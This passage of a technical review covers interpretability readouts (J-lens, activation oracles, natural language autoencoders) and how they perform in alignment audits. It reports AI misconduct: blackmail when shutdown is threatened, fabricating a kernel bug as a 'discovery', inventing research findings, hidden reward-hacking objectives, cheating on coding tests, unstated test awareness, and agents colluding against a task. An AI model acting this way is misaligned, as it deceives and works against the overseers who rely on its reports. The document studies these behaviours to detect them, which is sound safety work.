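Anthropic's researchers interpret the first two rows as a division between automatic tasks and those that require the model to infer something and then work with it. The difference could also come from the form of the answer. The model mostly picks an option, gives a short judgement or copies words from the text in the tasks where performance holds up, but has to produce its own content words in the tasks where performance drops sharply. The J-lens averages over effects on later tokens, so its strongest vectors may include words the model will need a few tokens later, and the researchers spared only likely next tokens. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but only MMLU supplies the possible answers. Running the same questions with and without answer options would show how much of the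 loss comes from the format.

The mathematics problems are less open to this objection because they are the same in both conditions. Removal did much more harm when Sonnet 4.5 had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. Anthropic's explanation is that written steps replace hidden ones. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out steps, the model has to keep 21 and then 42 in its activations until later layers use them. If it writes "21", attention can retrieve the number from the text, and each new step requires only one operation. The swaps on this calculation fit the explanation, since the first addition did not seem to need its operands in the lens content, and only its result appeared there.

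*JLence* did not find the same selectivity in smaller models. In Gemma-2-9b-it, it removed a fixed set of 40 directions that captured much of the J-space, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions:

| Ability | Loss after removing J-space directions | Loss after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic tasks | 17.4% | 42.9% |

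If reasoning depended especially on the J-space, removing these directions should have harmed it far more than removing random ones did. A fixed set is less precise than the ten strongest vectors at each position, but *JLence* also tried choosing the directions separately for each position in two Qwen2.5 models. Reasoning didn't collapse there either, and removing random directions did at least as much damage. The reproduction used little text to fit its lenses and didn't use gradient pursuit, so we can't tell from its results whether the selectivity in Sonnet 4.5 depends on the model's size or on Anthropic's procedure.

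## Readers that describe activations in sentences

A sentence can make explicit what a word list leaves unclear, for example that the question concerns a spider and that the answer will be its number of legs. Researchers train a second language model, the reader, to take an activation as input and describe it in sentences. Training the reader does not change the model under study, but the reader has billions of weights of its own. These encode a lot about the world and about what text usually looks like, so the reader can write a plausible sentence whether or not the activation supports it. Researchers call a fluent description without such support a confabulation.

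The first readers needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an activation into a prompt where a word would normally go and let the model continue the text. LatentQA (2024) instead trained a model on questions and answers about activations. In one example, the activation came from a conversation in which the assistant had agreed to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and the question was how the assistant engages the user. The researchers knew the answer from the earlier instruction. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), this kind of training works much better than prompting alone.

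### Activation oracles

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained such a reader on a wider mix of tasks and called it an activation oracle. The oracle is a copy of the studied model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language*, describe how it works:

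1. Run the studied model on a prompt and store its activations h₁, …, h_K at one layer, for example at the last ten tokens.
2. Give the oracle a separate prompt that names the layer, contains K placeholder tokens and ends with a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. At an early layer of the oracle, add each stored activation to the oracle's own activation r_k at the matching placeholder.
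4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The formula for the third step is

r̃_k = r_k + s ‖r_k‖ h_k / ‖h_k‖

where s sets the strength and is normally 1. If r = (6, 8), which has length 10, and h = (0, 5), the result is (6, 8) + 10 × (0, 1) = (6, 18). An activation of (0, 50) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its length. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because overwriting r made the activations at these positions grow about 100,000-fold during training.

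The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about a system prompt, some are yes-or-no classifications, and in others the oracle has to predict the tokens around the stored activations. This last task needs no labels because those tokens are already in the text.

The choice of layer can greatly affect how well an oracle works. On Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues' oracle named a hidden word in 41% of cases when given activations from 75% of the way through the model, and in 6% when given activations from halfway through.

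### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers are already known. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, instead uses the activation itself as the training target. Its two parts are both made from copies of the studied model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's input vector and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor is trained to recover the activation from this text alone. The reconstructor consists of the model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a fitted linear map and a constant.

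Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length one, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because its output is a sequence of discrete words and the error can't pass back through them as a derivative. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For each activation it writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

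This objective does not require readable text. Two copies of a model could learn a code that no person understands, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's style close to this starting point. To check for a hidden code, they reordered the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

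They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. After training on the summaries alone, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

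That looks far better than the tenth or less that the J-space accounts for, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. An NLA uses up to 500 tokens of text instead of about 25 fixed vectors, and its reconstructor has learned what activations usually look like. The reconstructor can therefore fill in much that is missing from a description such as "a historical chronicle about the Joseon dynasty, cut off in the middle of a name".

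Editing a description tests its content more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The next line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time or somewhat more, depending on the strength of the edit, though some completions were odd. Since the new description contained the word "mouse", the edit may simply have promoted that word.

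Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting vector at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile and apparently didn't replicate through the public interface.

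### Whether a reader only recovers the text

An activation carries a good deal of information about the text that produced it, so a reader could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any language model could if given the text itself. Such a reader would do well on many tests but give a researcher no new information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with access to the original text would probably score highly on all five of their main evaluations.

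Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train and test oracles in ways that make this shortcut less useful. They had a model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly available from the activations for that part. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised an oracle's score on AObench, their new benchmark, from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing scores 0. Reading several layers, training on the model's own outputs and injecting the activations more strongly brought the score to 0.435. The new oracle was also less vague and invented fewer details, although the researchers call its capability gains marginal.

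In one of their tests, oracles had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the activation at the last token, and 2.10 when given activations at the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it received the same question and the full text. On narrower classification tasks, oracles did not beat simple linear probes, even with extra training for the task.

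The hidden-word task controls for the confound better. Researchers train a model to give hints about a word such as "moon" without writing it, then ask the oracle for the word. Reconstructing the text can't produce the answer if the activations come from a prompt like "Hint me", but if they come from the model's reply, the oracle might reconstruct the hint and infer the word from it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave the model either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. It answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. This is good evidence that the activations held information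 the model didn't give when asked, though the verbaliser may have done part of the inference. The advantage also depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which leaves less for the descriptions to add.

Explaining a particular decision seems to be harder. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to test whether it had caused the error, and asked a judge to infer this from the NLA's description. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes they tried to the NLA helped. Karvonen and colleagues found that several activation readers, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to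 the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

### What reconstruction rewards

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. In their example, an NLA produces a description with two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second, which an auditor would care about, could be false without lowering the score.

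Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related topic did more damage than deleting false claims on an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor rewards closeness rather than truth, since a false claim about the right dynasty still points to roughly the right activation. The experiment covered only claims about the text, so it can't show whether claims about the model's reasoning are accurate.

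*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this distinction on one of the released NLAs. The reconstructor turned pairs of descriptions into vectors, and the test measured which vector was closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. It was closer in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons with a version of itself that had one claim changed to something absent from the conversation. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

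The test assumes that the NLA's original description is true. If the original claim was already false, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and neither should be expected to give a better reconstruction. Some of the failure may therefore come from the verbaliser rather than from the reconstructor's insensitivity to detail.

False claims are common enough to matter. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split descriptions into single claims and check each against the source text. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. The same descriptions still let another model answer questions about the text's topic, sentiment and grammar with 79% to 86% accuracy. One source text gave Jonn Hart as a stage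 name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name. The NLA correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but its description gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

These percentages can count correct claims as errors. For example, an NLA's output may correctly describe a model's plan to rhyme with "rabbit", but the source text doesn't support that claim because the model hasn't written the word yet. Still, the invented names show that many of the claims are plainly wrong.

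Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed roughly constant on Claude models. The two studies used different models and judges, but neither found the decline one would expect if better reconstruction required more truthful descriptions.

Part of the problem is that squared error rewards only some kinds of information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. For vectors of length one, however, the lowest average error the reconstructor can reach is

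2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the description. The mean of the two horizontal vectors is zero, as is the mean of all four, so the error stays at 2 and the verbaliser gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now settles the matter. The new objective reduced unsupported claims in all three models, while accuracy on the questions about the text hardly changed:

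| Studied model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims were still unsupported, since Flow-NLA doesn't reward truth directly either. To reward it directly, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised ones it could refute. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Such a judge can check only claims that the text confirms or refutes, so it can't directly check claims about a model's intentions.

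More training on reconstruction doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every evaluation improved over the first 100 steps. By step 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the descriptions had become less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem or to reveal a book's period. Such details may take up space that the verbaliser can use for content that helps reconstruction more.

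For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims about the text were more often true. They then test the resulting hypotheses by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that an independent test may not exist for hidden goals, where researchers most need the tool.

### Blind spots from training the reader

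A reader can also leave out something the activation contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version. They expected an oracle to become a specialist in the model it was trained on. For models that gave hints freely, the opposite happened:

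| Oracle's training activations came from | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Each oracle had trouble reporting the word it was trained on. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. A linear probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle, so the information was present but didn't reach the answer. Removing the adapter from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability.

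One possible reason is that the hidden word was in the background of every training example, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their word, and the study covers only one base model. The result still gives auditors a reason to try an oracle trained on the original model before one trained on the suspect model. NLAs may differ, because they have to describe whatever helps reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents using an NLA trained starting from a deliberately misaligned model found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% without the NLA.

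### Whether a reader's confidence means anything

An oracle's answer has the same tone whether it is right or wrong. Torrielli and colleagues used the hidden-word task, which has exact answers, to look for a usable measure of confidence. They tested four oracles on 20 words, with 6,000 samples for each method. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an oracle with 90% stated confidence and 40% accuracy has an error of 50 percentage points.

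| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when scoring 20 candidates | Calibration error, confidence written as a number | Calibration error, agreement among 20 answers | Calibration error, candidate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 58 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 75 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 78 | 18 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 56 | 13 | 13 |

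Asking the oracle for its confidence was useless. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed worked much better. With a similar filter, Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which were a fifth of the total.

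The gain from candidate scores shows that oracles contain more information than appears in their answers. In free text, they often wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", which took probability away from the right word. Answers to yes-or-no questions leave out information in the same way. Bauer and colleagues tested one oracle for detecting sycophancy that was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

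An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidate goals to score, so agreement between samples is the most reliable of these measures. However, it can't detect an error that the oracle makes consistently, such as a blind spot from its training.

### Sentences compared with word lists

With the J-lens, a researcher can calculate how much each part of an activation contributed to a word's score. A verbaliser doesn't provide this breakdown, and it can add its own inferences. It might infer "spider" from an activation that represents only "webs" and "legs", even if the studied model never did. The verbaliser's sentence is therefore weaker evidence for an intermediate concept than it looks. However, a verbaliser can in principle read information that isn't stored along a direction, which lenses and linear probes would miss.

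A failing logit lens often produces fragments that a researcher will recognise as noise, whereas a false sentence from an NLA can be as fluent as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an oracle's errors harder to spot than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a false explanation around the question. When they asked an oracle about a refusal to help bypass electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Simple changes in wording also shifted their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points.

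The oracle lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced alongside the J-lens, lies between the two approaches. Its reader, a trained copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, describes an activation in phrases of any length. Like the template lens, it can therefore name concepts that take several tokens, but it needs no vocabulary chosen in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* explains that the full method can also turn these phrases back into directions and use them to rebuild the activation. Anthropic hasn't released its reader, but a public version exists for Qwen3.6-27B.

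Describing activations in sentences takes far more compute than listing words. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 GPUs, longer than fitting a J-lens to Inkling, a model about 35 times as large, on sixteen H200s. The difference is even larger when the methods are used. At about 500 tokens per description, an NLA has to generate five million tokens to cover a 10,000-token transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical at roughly that scale.

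To generate fewer descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described only the average. How well this worked depended on how much of the text carried the relevant content. Hidden words showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so wider averages made them harder to recover. When Qwen3-8B invented a record because a tool was broken, signs of the invention, such as "mock license records", appeared throughout the invented passage. Averaging made these signs easier to find until the window became longer than the passage.

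## Audits of deployed models and deliberately misaligned ones

In an alignment audit, researchers look for harmful tendencies in a model and for the reasons behind suspicious behaviour. They have used readouts in two ways. In a case report, they apply a lens to one transcript and describe the words they find. In a detection test, they score many transcripts, with and without the property they are looking for, and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. Case reports can suggest new explanations, but only detection tests give an error rate.

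### The blackmail scenario

One scenario from earlier safety research tests whether an AI assistant will resort to blackmail. The assistant has access to a company's email, where it learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports what the J-lens showed while Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails, before it had written anything.

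At the emails about the affair, the lists included "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation", and just before the model's turn, "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". Some of these words only describe the emails. "Leverage" is more informative than "scandal" because it names a use for the information, but the model might represent it only because it detects that the story is set up for the assistant to use the information this way.

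"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. Anthropic's researchers tested whether this recognition affected its behaviour. They went through the top 20 words for six versions of the prompt and picked out 28 tokens that expressed artificiality, such as "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". They then removed the lens vectors for these tokens at every position in the workspace layers and sampled 30 responses to each prompt:

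| | Unedited model | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the edited runs the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

The invited reviewer objects that the edit also changes which words the model writes. Removing the vector for "scenario" makes the model less likely to write "scenario". Since each new token depends on the text so far, reasoning that never mentions a test can lead to a different decision. The edit might therefore work by preventing the model from writing about a test, regardless of what it had recognised internally. Banning the same words from the output while leaving the activations unchanged would test this.

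The unedited runs give some evidence against this explanation. The model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the edited model's rate of 7%, about four of those runs should have included an attempt. That is a small number, though, and runs without a stated suspicion may differ from the others in other ways. The edit may also have caused general damage, because it removed 28 directions across half the network. Removing 28 unrelated lens vectors would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of words.

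### Search results that the model took for an attack

In another audit, an auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the agent returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 left these claims out of its answer and reported progress in interpretability that it had made up.

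The J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison" at a position inside the search results, which suggests that the model treated the results as a prompt injection. That would explain why it ignored them, but not why it invented others. From the transcript alone, the model seems instead to be hiding bad news about its developer. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the lens showed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure" at the question mark.

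The invited reviewer found the case very impressive because they hadn't thought of a prompt injection when they first read the transcript. Anthropic's researchers also say that the model omitted the results because it recognized a prompt injection. They could test this by removing the vectors for "fake" and "injection" and checking whether the model then mentions the results.

### Two cases from the Opus 4.6 audit

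Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined a session in which the model had to find a bug in an operating-system kernel. After failing, it planned to insert a bug itself and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the reasoning turned towards this plan, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. "Fake" then stayed in the J-lens lists while the reasoning alternated between the fabrication and another honest attempt.

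In the other case, a tool returned a wrong value and the model reported the correct one without mentioning the discrepancy. The J-lens showed "hiding" when the model called the tool and "secret" just after the wrong output. "Hiding" appeared before the wrong output existed, which counts against reading these words as signs of planned deception. Anthropic's researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

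Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a similar case with an NLA. A rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and they mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers' attribution graph, built from sparse autoencoder features, also indicated that the model relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool's. The model seems to have used its own arithmetic and registered the discrepancy as it answered. An auditor who saw only the words "hiding" and "secret" could easily have reached a worse conclusion.

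### A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks

Nobody knows for certain what a production model was representing internally in such cases. This is easier to work out in model organisms, because researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model.

MacDiarmid and colleagues built a deliberately misaligned model. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described particular ways to cheat on coding tasks. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the model then learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training made it behave well in conversations but not when it worked as a coding agent. Anthropic's researchers compared the model after each of these stages with a baseline trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning.

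The researchers gave all four versions 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They made each response begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the J-lens's top ten at that token. When the prompt asked for code to validate credit-card numbers, the baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the lists for the other versions contained "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately".

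Across all 40 prompts, the lens showed almost no deception words in the baseline. The counts were substantial after training on the documents, rose further with reinforcement learning, and fell partway back with safety training. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no deception words in any version.

The counts after the first stage make it harder to interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent. By then the model had read about cheating but had not yet undergone the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. The words might reflect the subject of the documents, which would also explain why they appeared only on coding prompts. Alternatively, the documents might have given the model a tendency to cheat that reinforcement learning then strengthened. Comparing the word counts with how often each version cheats would help distinguish these explanations.

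### A model that tries to please its reward model

Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models, which score responses during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and hide this objective from users.

Anthropic's researchers checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words at the start of the response. They used neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touched on one of the biases (a recipe for banana bread), and questions about the model itself. The two words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often for the bias-related requests. Neither appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model.

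This result impressed the invited reviewer because many researchers had originally spent considerable time uncovering the objective. The reviewer also warned that training a model organism may make it represent the narrow subject of its training all the time. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on a multiplication problem, which fits that concern. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the training documents described an invented academic paper about the biases of reward models, so the two words name the documents' main subject.

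A better baseline would be a model trained on the same documents but never taught to exploit the biases. If "reward" and "bias" also appeared in that model's readouts, the words would reflect the training documents rather than the model's goal. A production model that acquired a bad goal by accident wouldn't have been trained on thousands of documents naming that goal, so traces of the goal could be fainter or hard to name in one word.

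The researchers also knew which words to look for. Most of the other words in the lists were unremarkable, such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor without that knowledge might have overlooked "reward".

### Scoring test awareness with two words

The system cards that companies publish with new models usually measure test awareness by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for statements about being tested. This can mislead, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned without prompting that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

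*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to examine activations. The system cards it discusses, the latest from June 2026, came out before the J-lens.

Anthropic's researchers turned the J-lens into a simple measure of test awareness:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

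The unrelated words were everyday nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". The researchers averaged the result over the workspace layers. The standard way to evaluate such a score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

The researchers could not observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they compared the J-lens score with NLA descriptions. In about 94,000 turns from automated audits, a grader flagged 198 descriptions as signs of unstated test awareness. The J-lens score separated these from 594 unflagged cases with an AUC of 0.853. This AUC measures how well two readouts of the same model agree, not how accurately the J-lens score detects test awareness, since both readouts may make the same mistakes.

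The researchers then changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. Steering its activations towards "test" raised the score on all six sets of prompts. Rewriting prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Comparing tests with real traffic gave more mixed results. Of 16 sets of test transcripts, 12 scored above Anthropic's internal coding sessions and 10 scored above ordinary conversations.

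"Fictional" can also appear for other reasons. When Sonnet 4.5 was playing a character, the word often ranked high at the start of its turn, which is also where the score was measured for the comparison with the NLA. The researchers suggest adding more words and having a language model filter out cases like this.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model on edited reasoning that mentioned neither the test nor the symbol. The finished model seldom wrote about being tested, but the presence or absence of § in each answer labelled the prompt by whether the model had apparently recognised a test.

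How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model is told about being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the system prompt said the model was being evaluated. Telling the model it was not being evaluated brought the rate below 1% in each set of prompts where the researchers tried this.

By default, the model marked 99.7% of multiple-choice questions from MMLU but few harmful requests. The label correlated with the original Qwen model's written remarks about test-like questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not with its remarks about users who intended to test it (−0.09). The label therefore mainly indicates whether the model recognised an exam question, rather than whether it suspected that a blackmail story was staged.

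The researchers tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They used ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens words, and an activation oracle that they asked whether the model believed it was in an evaluation. They fitted all of these on the original Qwen model, so none had any information about what § meant. The readouts worked best just before the model began its reasoning:

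| Prompts | J-lens, "fictional" and "simulation" | J-lens, longer word lists | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (agent tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
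| Median AUC | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The original two words did barely better than guessing. They may suit staged scenarios better than exam questions, since exam questions are not fictional. The longer lists included "exam", "benchmark" and "score", and the researchers subtracted a matching score for words about real use, such as "customer" and "production".

The 0.717 is probably too optimistic, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of 22 scoring methods using these same results. An auditor would have to choose the words before knowing the answers. For comparison, the researchers also tested 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, choosing layers the same way as for the probes. The 95th percentile of the scores for these directions was 0.692, which is higher than the best probe's score and only slightly lower than the best J-lens score.

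The BBH results provide little evidence about test awareness in general. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a readout could score well on BBH by detecting the prompt format.

Some of the apparent errors may also come from the label. On tasks where the model worked as an agent, § stayed rare even when the system prompt included notice of an evaluation, so a missing § doesn't always mean that the model failed to recognise a test. The training could also have moved the relevant representations away from the locations read by tools fitted on the original model.

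### Following a hint without mentioning it

Another detection test, reported in a comment by a reader of the invited review, used a model organism that sometimes follows a hint in the prompt without saying so. The commenter used a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B and pre-registered the analysis, fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the results. Pre-registration prevents researchers from choosing the words or the threshold afterwards.

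On new examples, the J-lens detected the behaviour with an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that used only word frequencies in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test didn't establish that the lens adds anything to reading the transcript.

As a control, the commenter gave prompts without hints the labels of their hinted counterparts. The lens scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance, but the confidence interval (0.532 to 0.659) excludes 0.5, so the lens may have picked up something about the prompts themselves. The lens scored 0.620 with the model's written reasoning removed, compared with 0.59 in a control with random stretches of text removed instead.

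### Collusion between agents

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, applied the J-lens to groups of four AI agents working on a shared task. In some runs, two of the agents received private instructions to work together against the task. Just before the agents replied, the J-lens's top ten contained a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluders running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 33 when the same 100 agents had honest instructions.

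Part of this gap may come from the instructions, because mentioning a concept in a prompt often makes it appear in the lens output. Words for remorse appeared for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents, a difference that is harder to explain this way because instructions to collude are unlikely to mention remorse.

To detect collusion without a list of suspicious words, Molinari and Bettineschi looked for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest. They split each agent's activation into lens vectors by gradient pursuit and calculated each word's share z of the total weight. For agents A and B, the score for one word is

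r = √(z_A z_B) − average of the same quantity over the four pairs that link A or B to an outsider

with negative results set to zero. Suppose "conceal" has a share of 0.16 in A, 0.09 in B, 0.01 in C and zero in D. The value for A and B is √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. The four pairs with outsiders have values of 0.04, 0.03, 0 and 0, which average 0.0175, so r is about 0.10. The method averages these scores over words, layers and turns, and rates each run by its most suspicious pair.

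The table compares this method with a fixed list of collusion words and with probes trained on labelled examples. It gives the mean AUC over four open models:

| Detector | Main scenarios | Secret signals in a card game | Agents with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on labelled runs | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| Shared concepts, no labels | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.519 |
| List of collusion words | 0.745 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

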